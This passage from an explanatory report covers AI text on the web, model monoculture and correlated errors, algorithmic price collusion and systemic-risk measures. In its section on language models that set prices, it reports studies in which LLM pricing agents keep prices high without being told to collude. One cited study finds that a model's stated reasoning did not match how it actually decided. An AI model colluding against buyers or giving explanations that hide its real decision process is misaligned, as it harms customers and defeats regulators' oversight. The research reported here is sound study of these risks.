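| He and Govindan | English sites that are mostly AI text, January–July 2026 | 20.9% | Flags 0.12% of human sites; misses about 2% of AI sites, and more if they use the newest models |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English sites, mid-2025 | 35% | No errors on texts over 50 words, but only 20 human and 20 AI texts at each length |

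The detector made no errors on 20 human texts, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 14%. A better reason to trust the 35% figure is that the detector found almost no AI text on sites from before ChatGPT's release.

Estimates differ partly because researchers counted different things. AI text makes up a larger share of new pages than of all pages, which include decades of older writing. In the Pew Research Center sample, 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI, although Pew notes that only 10–15% of pages carry a date. The share among all pages can keep rising after the share among new pages has stopped. Visokay and colleagues found the share among all pages growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025, but they note that the firm Graphite found a roughly stable share among new English articles over much of the same period.

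The gap between Pew's 10% and Visokay and colleagues' 24% is harder to explain, because both studies used Common Crawl and the same open detector. For pages only in English, Visokay and colleagues' estimate is even higher, at 33%. Correcting the Pew figure for a 1% false positive rate and a 72% detection rate would raise it only to about 13%. Different cut-off scores and rules for excluding short pages may account for some of the remaining gap. Any single figure for "the web" is probably uncertain by a factor of two or three.

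Estimates for languages other than English are weaker still. Visokay and colleagues put the AI share at 17%, but this assumes a detection rate of only 36%, which comes from tests on text by 2023 models. With the same number of flagged pages, the estimate would be about 12% if the true detection rate were 50%, or about 25% if it were 25%. More than half of the non-English pages were in languages that the tests did not cover.

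AI text is also less common where developers are likely to look for good data. Its share was 12% on the most widely linked sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 28% on the least linked ones. It is also unclear whether the web has become less accurate. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between the amount of AI text in a month's new sites and the rate of false claims. AI-written sites were more similar to one another in meaning than human-written ones, which is the kind of narrowing that collapse theory predicts. But both results are based on only 33 monthly samples, so the study could have missed a small fall in accuracy.

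### Traces of AI on Stack Exchange

Researchers can also look for AI's influence in the vocabulary of a whole collection, without deciding who wrote each text. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (Liu, November 2026) tracked 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "ensure", in 3.8 million answers on 170 sites. By the second quarter of 2023, use of these words was about 14% above its 2019 to 2022 trend. Among 1,000 lists of equally common ordinary words, each compared with its own trend over the same years, the largest rise was about 7%.

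The change varied widely between sites. On the third of sites where people had edited answers least before ChatGPT's release, the words became about 29% more common relative to ordinary words, while on the most edited third they did not change. Editors removing AI text does not seem to explain this difference, because it also appears among answers that nobody edited, and it is associated with how often authors revise their own answers rather than how often others correct them. People who revise their own work may have used chatbots less.

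The 14% rise in these words isn't an estimate of the share of answers AI wrote, because Liu had no data on who used a model, and people may pick up the words by reading AI text. The data end in March 2024 and exclude Stack Overflow, where activity had collapsed. Developers often train on Stack Exchange, but they can infer little about the quality of any particular site from one estimate for the whole network.

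### Websites that withdraw their text

Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but the file can't enforce the request. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of tokens covered by such restrictions on AI crawlers rose from almost none to more than 5% in the training sets studied, and to more than a quarter among tokens from the most actively maintained sites.

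Ordinary sites opt out far less. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) checked 3.4 million sites in five European countries in October 2026 and found opt-out rates between 0.70% in Germany and 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Default settings on shop and hosting platforms, rather than owners' own choices, produced 78% of the Czech opt-outs, so a single company's decision can determine whether a large part of a country's web is opted out.

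Even these rates are too low, because Lawenda took the sites from Common Crawl, which leaves out those that block its crawler. A random sample of Slovak domains showed that the Common Crawl list missed about a third of opt-outs. Most of the estimates of AI text above also rely on Common Crawl, so if the missing sites contain more human writing than the rest, those estimates overstate AI's share of the whole web.

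Sites that block AI crawlers may also be more reliable than those that don't. Lawenda cites a finding that 60.0% of reputable news sites disallow at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Suppose a data set draws on 100 of each and its developer respects every such rule. It would keep 40 reputable sites and about 91 misinformation sites. Even if no one published any AI-generated text, the reputable share would fall from half to less than a third.

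Withdrawal mainly affects new text, since developers may still hold older copies. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) found that an image data set built from Common Crawl's archive includes many sites that now block its crawler, and suggests that they opted out after it had copied their pages. Whether withdrawal is a harm depends on whose interests one counts. Readers can still open the pages, and owners may save on server costs or earn a fee. The loss falls on people who want to reuse the text, including some the owners never meant to exclude. *terms.txt* reports a warning that publishers who react to commercial crawlers also shut out archives and researchers, because robots.txt can't be used to distinguish between them.

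### Who bears the damage?

Large developers can pay for better filters and for data they can no longer crawl, as Amazon, Meta and Microsoft do for Wikipedia's data feed. He and Govindan used a free detector that often misses text from the newest models, and estimated that a commercial detector that could catch such text would cost more than 300 times as much. University researchers and small companies mostly depend on free archives and free tools, so the same decline in the open web harms them more.

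Speakers of less-used languages face a similar disadvantage. A filter based on the open detector that Visokay and colleagues tested would miss nearly two-thirds of AI text in languages other than English. The same amount of AI text also makes up a larger share of a collection with less human writing. A million AI-written pages would be 1% of a collection with 99 million human pages, but half of one with a million. This mechanism is plausible, but no resulting loss has been measured so far. Non-English pages contain less AI text than English ones on average, and the available estimate does not separate small languages from large ones.

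### What would show damage in a deployed model?

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as error well above that of a model trained on the same amount of natural data. A developer could use this baseline by training two otherwise identical models, one on human text and one on an equal amount of recently crawled text after the usual filtering. The developer would then test both on new human writing, scoring rare subjects and small languages separately because an average can stay level while rare cases get worse.

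Human-only text for this comparison gets harder to collect every year. Text from before 2022 is a safe choice, but a model trained on it will know less about recent events, and the test has to distinguish that missing knowledge from model collapse. Comparing successive AI products cannot replace this test because newer models, which outperform older ones on most tests, also benefit from more computing power and better training methods. Those improvements could hide any damage from AI-generated training data.

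The collapse experiments described above used language models with at most 125 million parameters, far smaller than the models behind today's chatbots, and none measured damage in a deployed model. Large developers have the data and computing power to run the comparison at full scale, but unless they publish the results, no one else will learn whether the web data they all use is getting worse.

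## Do AI models make people's outputs and errors more alike?

When many people make decisions using the same or similar models, their outputs and errors tend to be alike. Researchers call this monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop. It can damage a shared system even when every user benefits from the model. For example, a good applicant whom one employer overlooks can still be hired by another, unless both use models that make the same mistake.

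### How a better ranking can lead to worse hiring

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own reviewers, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in a random order, each taking the highest remaining candidate on its ranking.

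Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. The rankings follow the Mallows model, one of the kinds of noise that Kleinberg and Raghavan consider, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Each firm's own reviewers put the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm does so 59.5% of the time. The average value of a firm's hire is then:

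| | Rival uses its own reviewers | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own reviewers | 1.241 | 1.230 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.272 | 1.233 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does. But if both use it, each gets 1.233, less than the 1.241 each would get if both used their own reviewers. When the algorithm ranks the best candidate last, neither firm hires that person, and this happens 12.9% of the time. With separate reviewers, the second firm can correct the first firm's mistake, so the best candidate is left without a job 11.6% of the time.

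Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, some algorithm more accurate than the firms' reviewers will have this effect, however good those reviewers are. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that chooses second must do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. The Mallows model always meets both conditions.

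The harm can be small and limited to a narrow range of conditions. In the example above, the loss is 0.7%, and it arises only if the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with its own reviewers. Above it, the algorithm's accuracy makes up for the lost second opinion. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples, with three candidates and normally distributed errors, the loss is about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's result falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. They also found that with some kinds of noise, sharing a ranking does no harm or even helps.

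Later work on hiring is fairly reassuring about the overall loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that firms can do much better if they take into account that their rivals use the same scores, instead of all interviewing the same top candidates.

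### When every system rejects the same person

A small average loss can still fall heavily on a few people. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, use the term outcome homogenization for the tendency of the same individuals to get a bad result from every system. They measure it as a ratio:

homogenization = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates.

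The denominator is the share of people that every system would be expected to fail if the systems failed people independently. Suppose three lenders each reject 20% of applicants. If their decisions were independent, 0.8% of applicants would be rejected by all three. If the observed share is 4%, homogenization is 4% divided by 0.8%, or 5. If all three lenders use the same model, 20% of applicants are rejected by all three and the ratio is 25. The ratio is a poor measure of how many people are affected, because its maximum depends on the failure rates. Three identical lenders that each reject 10% of applicants would have a ratio of 100, although they would shut out half as many people.

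Bommasani and colleagues tested whether models that share training data fail the same people. Using US census records, they trained models to predict whether someone had a job, their income relative to the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. They trained the models either all on the same people's records or each on a separate random sample. Across this and other data sets, error rates were nearly identical under both approaches, but models that shared records generally failed the same individuals more often. In the census data, the effect was much weaker for racial groups than for individuals, so an audit that only compares groups could miss it.

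Sharing a large pre-trained model gave mixed results. Image classifiers built on the same pre-trained model failed the same people less often than classifiers trained from scratch, although the researchers had expected the opposite. All these experiments counted wrong predictions as failures and did not measure whether anyone lost a job or loan.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) identifies one way shared data can exclude people. Suppose qualified applicants from an unusual background make up one in a thousand people. A random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of including none of them, and every model trained on that sample may then reject all such applicants. Training more models on the same records would not help, but a sample of 5,000 would cut the chance to 0.7%. Other failures come from random choices made during training, and retraining separately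 for each firm can help with those.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), the philosopher Brian Hedden and Manish Raghavan, who co-created the two-firm model, argue that critics exaggerate the danger of exclusion. They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, sharing an algorithm can change who goes without a job but not how many people do. With three candidates and two jobs, one candidate always goes without. If all rankings are equally likely, a given candidate goes without under 2 of the 6 possible shared rankings and 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate rankings, which is a third either way.

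This argument is weaker where the number of places is not fixed. A bank can lend to everyone who scores above its threshold, so if banks share a model, more people may be unable to borrow from any of them. Hedden and Raghavan accept that separate algorithms would let more people through if thresholds were fixed, but they doubt that the number of jobs depends on how many applicants pass a threshold. They give more weight to the information lost when firms stop making independent judgements. Even then, a single algorithm that combined many different ones could match or outperform them, if anyone could build it.

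### How many opinions is a panel worth?

People also use panels of several models to grade answers or make forecasts, hoping that some will be right where others are wrong. Whether this works depends on error correlation, written ρ (rho), which is the degree to which two models are wrong on the same items. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together.

Suppose *N* judges are equally reliable, the error of each has variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

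σ²(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)/*N*.

With independent judges it would be σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

*N*(effective) = *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

The statistician Leslie Kish published this formula in 1965 for use in surveys. Ten judges with a correlation (ρ) of 0.7 are equivalent to 10/7.3, or about 1.4, independent judges. Adding judges hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, and a thousand such judges would be equivalent to 1.43.

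In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.70 among ten copies of one small model that traded on the answers to factual questions. They attribute much of this correlation to training on human preferences. Models from different families had a correlation of 0.40, which means ten of them are equivalent to about 2.2 independent models.

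A panel of larger models did no better. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between models was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Human panels also fall well short of independence, as Kohli estimates that ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on the same kinds of task.

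Judges can have a high ρ without influencing each other. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Across questions, the errors in two answers from the same model typically had a correlation of 0.91, so 30 answers were only about as informative as 1.1 independent ones. But on any one question, the answers varied independently around the model's average. The correlation came from the error in that average, which asking again could not correct.

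Fortuna and Bertalanič also warn against treating a low ρ as a sign of useful diversity. Adding random noise to every answer would lower the correlation and make each answer worse.

### Do different models give the same wrong answers?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared mistakes in two public collections of test results, one from the AI platform Hugging Face and one from HELM, a Stanford University project. Two good models will often agree because both are right, so the researchers considered only questions that both models got wrong and counted how often the models chose the same wrong answer.

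| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

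Random choice is a low baseline because models that err are more likely to pick some wrong answers than others. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and models that err pick one of them 70% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time. Two models that err independently would then agree 53.5% of the time (0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15²), not far below the 60% on HELM. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for differences in how often models pick each wrong answer or in how hard each question is.

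They also simulated hiring by 20 firms, each of which used a different model to rate real résumés and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the firms had chosen at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the gap can't all be counted as error.

The results were more mixed when the researchers fixed the number of jobs. If every firm used the same model, the best applicants were less likely to find work, but those who got jobs ended up at firms they liked better, because the same people received many offers and could choose. Firms did best when they used the newest model from each of several companies. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but for the firms, the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

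### Allowing for difficult questions

Two models can fail together because they share a flaw or because the question is hard for everyone. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard. Two models each have a 95% chance of getting an easy question right and a 25% chance of getting a hard one right, and their errors on any given question are independent. Each model is right 60% of the time. Both are wrong on (0.05² + 0.75²)/2, or 28%, of questions, compared with the 0.4², or 16%, you would expect from their overall accuracy alone. Their errors have a correlation of 0.51.

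Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much of the agreement between real models difficulty could explain. They used item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams. In its one-dimensional form, the probability that a model gets an item right is

*P*(right) = Φ(*a*θ + *d*),

where θ is the model's ability, *d* is how easy the item is, and *a* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The researchers estimated these quantities from the test results, subtracted each predicted probability from the actual result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and calculated the correlation between what was left over for each pair of models. A positive correlation means that the two models agree more than the baseline predicts. Each answer option counted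 as a separate item, so the method also picks up shared preferences for particular wrong answers.

One study compared agreement among 72 models on HELM and 451 on Hugging Face with four baselines. Two baselines came from earlier studies, including Kim and colleagues' work, and the third used only each model's ability. Models agreed substantially more than any of these three baselines predicted. The fourth also accounted for the difficulty of each item, and the excess agreement shrank greatly. For some pairs of models, it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

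This does not make panels of models any more reliable. In the example of easy and hard questions, ten models would be worth only 1.8 independent ones. Someone who relies on their majority vote is misled just as often whether the models fail together because the questions are hard or because they share a flaw. The reason matters for deciding what caused the harm. If the questions are hard for any model, a more diverse set of models would fail on them too, so monoculture is not the cause.

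### How similar models hide their similarity

The baseline that allows for difficulty also has a weakness, because the researchers have to estimate difficulty from the models' answers. If ten identical models take a test, they all get each question right or all get it wrong, so the method will rate every question as very easy or very hard. Difficulty then explains all their agreement, and the identical models appear independent.

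Jo and colleagues demonstrated this in a second experiment. They first analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM, which probably have much in common, and found almost no excess agreement. As they added models from other companies, the same OpenAI models began to show excess agreement. The added models got some of the "hard" questions right and some of the "easy" ones wrong, so difficulty could no longer explain all the agreement among the OpenAI models.

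The same thing happened with 57 simpler models that the researchers trained to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. Forty of them were random forests, which combine many decision trees. The random forests alone showed no clear correlation, but one appeared as the researchers added two other types of model and then 25 artificial ones whose errors were independent by design.

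They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. With two models, every question falls into one of four types: both right, both wrong, only the first right, or only the second right. Once the type is known, each model's result is certain, so there is no correlation left to explain. With *m* models, at most 2*ᵐ* types are needed. The baseline fits perfectly only because the agreement is now counted as a property of the questions. Less extreme baselines also reduce the unexplained correlation. When Jo and colleagues gave each model several kinds of ability instead of one, it moved towards zero.

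So no calculation can settle how much agreement is too much. Jo and colleagues recommend that researchers choose a varied set of models and questions, and use theory to decide which sources of agreement the baseline should account for. Someone asking whether models are more alike than their abilities imply might count shared training methods as part of the problem, while someone comparing two products from one company might include those methods in the baseline. Researchers should then try several reasonable baselines and, if the results differ, investigate why.

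Jo and colleagues followed their own advice by estimating two kinds of ability for each model and looking for groups. The HELM models fell along a single line from weak to strong. This could mean that they are independent apart from overall ability, or that they are too similar for the analysis to show what they share. The researchers did not settle which. The Hugging Face models formed two clusters, which tended to match the models' developers and families rather than strengths in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues concluded that there is some monoculture among these models.

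Kohli got around this problem by measuring difficulty from disagreement among the 100 human judges, which similar models cannot distort. On the main data set, independent judges would have been right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more often than the panel of nine was. Difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of that gap, depending on how finely Kohli divided it. This is better evidence of shared flaws than raw agreement, but not conclusive, because questions people find easy may still be hard for language models in general.

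### What people write

All of these results are about models. Whether using models makes people more alike is a separate question, and it has a more natural baseline, since people who have AI help can be compared with people who don't.

In an early experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative, especially when the writer was less creative to begin with. But those stories were more similar to one another than the stories people wrote alone, so writers gained individually while the collection became less varied, as in the hiring model.

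The effect may depend on the model. Padmakumar and He (2024) found that argumentative essays were less varied when people wrote them with InstructGPT, a model trained on human feedback, but found no significant loss of variety with the older GPT-3. The loss came mainly from the text that InstructGPT supplied, and the sentences people wrote themselves were no less varied.

Switching to another company's model may not restore much variety. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that different models' responses to creative tasks are much more alike than different people's are. That comparison doesn't show how using models affects people's own ideas. The growing resemblance between some Stack Overflow users' answers and GPT-3.5's is more relevant, although some of those users may have pasted in its text.

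### What people predict

Forecasting is a good way to study shared errors because forecasts can be checked against outcomes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to answer 568 settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Leaving out questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training made little difference.

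That correlation also needs a baseline. Spiro defines an error as the predicted probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors, even though neither had made any particular mistake. So some of the 0.77 reflects events that were hard for anyone to predict.

To test whether the models' errors had spread to people, Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, and compared the crowd's last forecast before November with its first after 1 February 2023. The crowd tended to move towards the models' answers, but crowds also move towards the truth as news arrives, and the models often leaned the right way. After allowing for the actual outcome, Spiro estimated that the crowd moved 2.3% of the distance from its earlier forecast to the models' answer (95%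 confidence interval −2.7% to 7.3%). If the crowd said 50% and the models said 80%, that would be a shift of 0.7 percentage points towards the models, with a confidence interval from 0.8 points away from them to 2.2 points towards them.

The result is not significant, but the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The timing weakens the study further, because for many questions the second forecast may have come only about two months after ChatGPT's release. Few people had built it into their work by then, and the three models Spiro used to measure the pull did not yet exist. Metaculus also attracts skilled forecasters, who have little reason to defer to a model. The crowd's average squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models.

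Spiro also compared which subjects people and models got wrong. Before ChatGPT's release, the crowd's biases across five subjects already had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' biases. On technology questions, both overestimated the chance of a yes by about 25 percentage points. Spiro attributes the similarity to the models having learned these biases from human writing. After the release, the correlation fell to −0.28, whereas it would be expected to rise if people were copying the models. With only five subjects, though, the change could easily be due to chance. If the models did learn their biases from people, a forecaster who consults one may treat its agreement as independent support, even though both learned the same mistake from the same sources.

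## Do shared models make markets less competitive or less stable?

Firms that use similar software to make decisions can harm a market even when the software works as intended. Buyers pay more if sellers' programs all learn to set high prices, and a market can crash if investors' programs all sell on the same day, even though each sale may be sensible on its own. The evidence on prices includes field data and court cases, while the evidence on crashes is mostly surveys and simulations.

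### How programs keep prices high without an agreement

Suppose two petrol stations each earn $1,000 a day at the competitive price and $1,500 if both charge more. A station that undercuts an expensive rival earns $2,200 that day and leaves the rival $500. If they competed for only one day, each would earn more by charging the low price, whatever the other did. But they compete every day. If a price cut sets off several days of low prices at both stations, the station that cut first gains $700 once and then loses $500 a day, so two days of retaliation make the cut unprofitable. When firms keep prices high this way without communicating, economists call it tacit collusion. Competition law mostly prohibits agreements, so such firms have often done nothing illegal.

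Simple learning programs can find this arrangement by themselves, as Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of the long-run profit (*Q*) it expects from each price in each situation. A situation might be the prices both firms charged last time. After every round the program corrects one entry:

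*Q*(new) = (1 − α)*Q*(old) + α(profit now + δ × best *Q* in the next situation),

where α is how fast it learns and δ is how much weight it gives to future profit. It usually picks the price with the highest entry and sometimes tries another at random. Nobody tells it to cooperate, but because the rival's last price is part of the situation, it can learn to answer a cut with a cut.

The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. A price cut led to a limited phase of punishment and then a gradual return to high prices. This also happened with different numbers of firms, unequal costs or demand, and several kinds of uncertainty. The punishment is evidence that the programs were not charging high prices simply because they had not yet learned to compete. Better learning would correct that failure, but it would not necessarily stop programs from punishing price cuts.

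Researchers can calculate the competitive price in a simulation and use it as an exact baseline, but in real markets nobody knows what prices would have been with full competition.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers did not know which stations had bought it, so they searched each station's price history for a structural break, a sudden and lasting change in signs of algorithmic pricing, such as how often the station changed its price. Most of the breaks came around 2017, which suggests that the method was finding real adopters.

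Adopters may differ from other stations in ways that also affect their profits. For example, a station that expected a new competitor might buy the software in response. The researchers therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters as an instrument, a factor that makes a station more likely to adopt the software but is unrelated to the station's local conditions.

In the study's 2020 draft, Assad and colleagues report that adoption raised margins (the gap between price and cost) only at stations with local competitors. Where there were two stations, margins rose only if both adopted. Two of the coauthors, Clark and Ershov, write that the increase was larger in more competitive markets.

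This pattern is better evidence about competition than the rise in margins is. If the software only predicted demand better, it should also have helped stations with no competitors and stations whose only competitor did not have it. It helped neither, so it probably weakened competition.

The software may have raised the prices drivers pay without learning to punish price cuts. If two programs can match any cut within minutes, a cut wins few customers, so neither station has much reason to make one. The study also inferred from stations' behaviour which ones had adopted the software, so it can't show whether two stations with the same supplier's software compete less than two with different software.

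### Language models that set prices

Unlike a Q-learning program, which starts with no knowledge of markets, a language model has been trained on text about price wars. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes work by Fish and colleagues, who say they ran the first experiments on whether language models set prices above the competitive level without being instructed to collude.

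*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) shows how such a test works. Two copies of GPT-4o sell slightly different products for 300 rounds, and each sees past prices and profits before choosing its next price. The paper compares the results with two calculated benchmarks: the prices two firms would set if they competed only once, and the prices a monopolist would set if it owned both firms. It tests both a "collusive" prompt and a "competitive" one, so the results reflect the model and its instructions together.

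A model's stated reasoning may not reveal collusion. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine language models in markets with two and three sellers, measuring separately whether each model reported its intentions accurately and whether its explanation matched the structure of its decisions. The most collusive model accurately reported its intention to cooperate, but its explanation did not match how it made decisions. The model with the most accurate explanations still charged more than the competitive price in both kinds of market, so a regulator who treated accurate explanations as a sign of competitive behavior would have missed it.

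A shopping platform's software, like a seller's, can learn to work against buyers. *Institutional AI* (2026), whose own experiment concerns rules for language-model sellers, cites work by Affonso (2026) in which a platform and its sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping agents, again without any agreement.

These experiments show that language models can sustain high prices in small simulated markets, but not how often the models do so for real firms, which may face new competitors or customers who stop buying.

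### Rents and the total overcharge

A shared supplier can also connect competitors directly. Starting in late 2022, renters in the United States sued the software company RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators, alleging that the software helped landlords collude to raise rents. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court has approved settlements in the case. Landlords have also settled with public authorities, including one that agreed to pay $7 million in penalties, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*.

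The renters' settlements cover anyone who paid rent to a landlord at a property licensed for RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025, according to the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The fund is $359,925,000. The settling defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right. The sum is what the two sides accepted to avoid a trial, so it doesn't measure the harm.

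Few tenants could prove a personal loss, because rents vary with the floor, the season and the condition of the apartment. But an economist can estimate the average overcharge and multiply it by the number of leases. Suppose rents rose by $130 a month in buildings that adopted pricing software and by $100 in similar buildings that did not, for an estimated overcharge of $30 a month. If individual rents typically differ by $200 from what the economist's model predicts, one tenant's extra $30 can't be distinguished from ordinary variation. But with 10,000 leases in each group both before and after adoption, the average overcharge would have a 95% confidence interval of about $22 to $38. For 100,000 tenants over a year, the total is $36 million, with an interval of about $27 million to $45 million.

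The real uncertainty would be larger because rents in the same building or city tend to move together. The baseline may also be wrong. If the other landlords charged $10 a month more because their competitors had raised rents, the true overcharge in the software buildings was $40 a month, and the total was $48 million. In that case, tenants in the other buildings also lost $10 a month, although their landlords never used the software, and a settlement limited to licensed properties would not compensate them.

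The overcharge also leaves out people who moved away or shared a flat because of the higher rent. They paid no overcharge, so measuring their loss requires a separate estimate of how many leases people would have signed at the lower rent.

Dividing the money is simpler. Each claimant in the RealPage case receives a share in proportion to rent paid (Levine, 2026, *Rented an Apartment Since 2018?*), so claimants have to document their rent but not their personal loss. This works like allocation by use, described earlier for firms that damage a shared system, except that it divides compensation among the people harmed.

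### Three measures of financial systemic risk

Financial regulators had to measure harm to a shared system long before AI firms did. A bank's failure can hurt people who never dealt with it. After the 2008 financial crisis, economists developed several ways to estimate how much each firm adds to the risk to the financial system.

Marginal expected shortfall (MES) is a firm's average loss on the market's worst days:

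MES = −*E*[*R*(firm) | *R*(market) ≤ *c*],

where *R* is a day's return, *c* is the cut-off for the worst 5% of days, and *E*[ | ] is the average on the days that meet the condition. If a bank's shares fell by 2%, 3%, 1%, 6% and 3% on the market's five worst days out of 100, its MES is 3%.

Delta-CoVaR compares the whole system in two situations. It builds on value at risk (VaR), the loss that a firm or a system exceeds only 5% of the time. CoVaR is the system's value at risk when a particular firm is in a given state, and

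ΔCoVaR = CoVaR(firm in distress) − CoVaR(firm in its normal state).

If the system's 5% tail loss is 2% when a bank is in its normal state and 5% when the bank is in distress, the bank's delta-CoVaR is 3 percentage points. The bank may not have caused the extra loss, since a fall in house prices could have hurt both the bank and the system.

SRISK estimates how much capital a firm would lack in a crisis. If regulators want a firm's equity to be at least a fraction *k* of its assets, then

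SRISK = *k* × debt − (1 − *k*) × equity × (1 − *L*),

where equity is the firm's current market value and *L* is the fraction of that value it would lose in the crisis. Suppose a bank has debts of $100 billion and equity of $10 billion, *k* is 8%, and a crisis would halve the equity. The bank would then have $105 billion in assets and need $8.4 billion of equity, but it would have only $5 billion. SRISK is the missing $3.4 billion. Adding up the shortfalls of all firms gives an estimate of how much money a rescue might require.

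Critics object that these measures depend on market prices, which are often high just before a crisis. If investors valued the same bank at $18 billion during a boom, SRISK would be −$0.28 billion, which means no shortfall, even though the bank's debts had not changed. An estimate of *L* from a calm period is also likely to be too low. Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier, who created delta-CoVaR, proposed a forward-looking version that uses features such as a bank's size and borrowing, partly because risk can build up while prices are calm.

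MES may also add nothing to β, which investors already knew. If a bank's shares usually move β times as much as the market, and the rest of their movement is unrelated to the market, MES equals β times the market's average loss on its worst days. It would then rank banks in the same order as β.

### An equivalent for AI providers

None of the three measures can be applied directly to a company that supplies AI to banks. An outage might cost its customers billions but the company only a few refunds, so its share price would be a poor measure of the damage. A delta-CoVaR for AI providers is only an analogy, but it shows what an analyst would need to know.

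Suppose each of ten banks has a 5% chance of losing $1 billion in a year for ordinary reasons, and these losses are independent. Their combined loss exceeds $2 billion less than 5% of the time. Now suppose six of the banks use the same provider's model to approve loans, and a flaw in it raises each one's chance of a loss to 50%. That threshold rises to $5 billion. The provider's equivalent of delta-CoVaR is the difference, $3 billion. Calculating it for real banks would require knowing which banks use the model for important decisions and how often a flaw would hurt several of them at once.

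An equivalent of SRISK would measure how much work would go undone if a provider had an outage. If the provider's customers need 100 units of work a day, other providers have room for 40, and staff can do 25 by hand, the shortfall is 35 units. Unlike SRISK, this calculation does not depend on share prices.

A flawed model could do more damage than an outage because nobody may notice the flaw for months. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. Institutions can have common exposures even when they use AI for different tasks, according to European Central Bank research reported in EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

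### What authorities monitor

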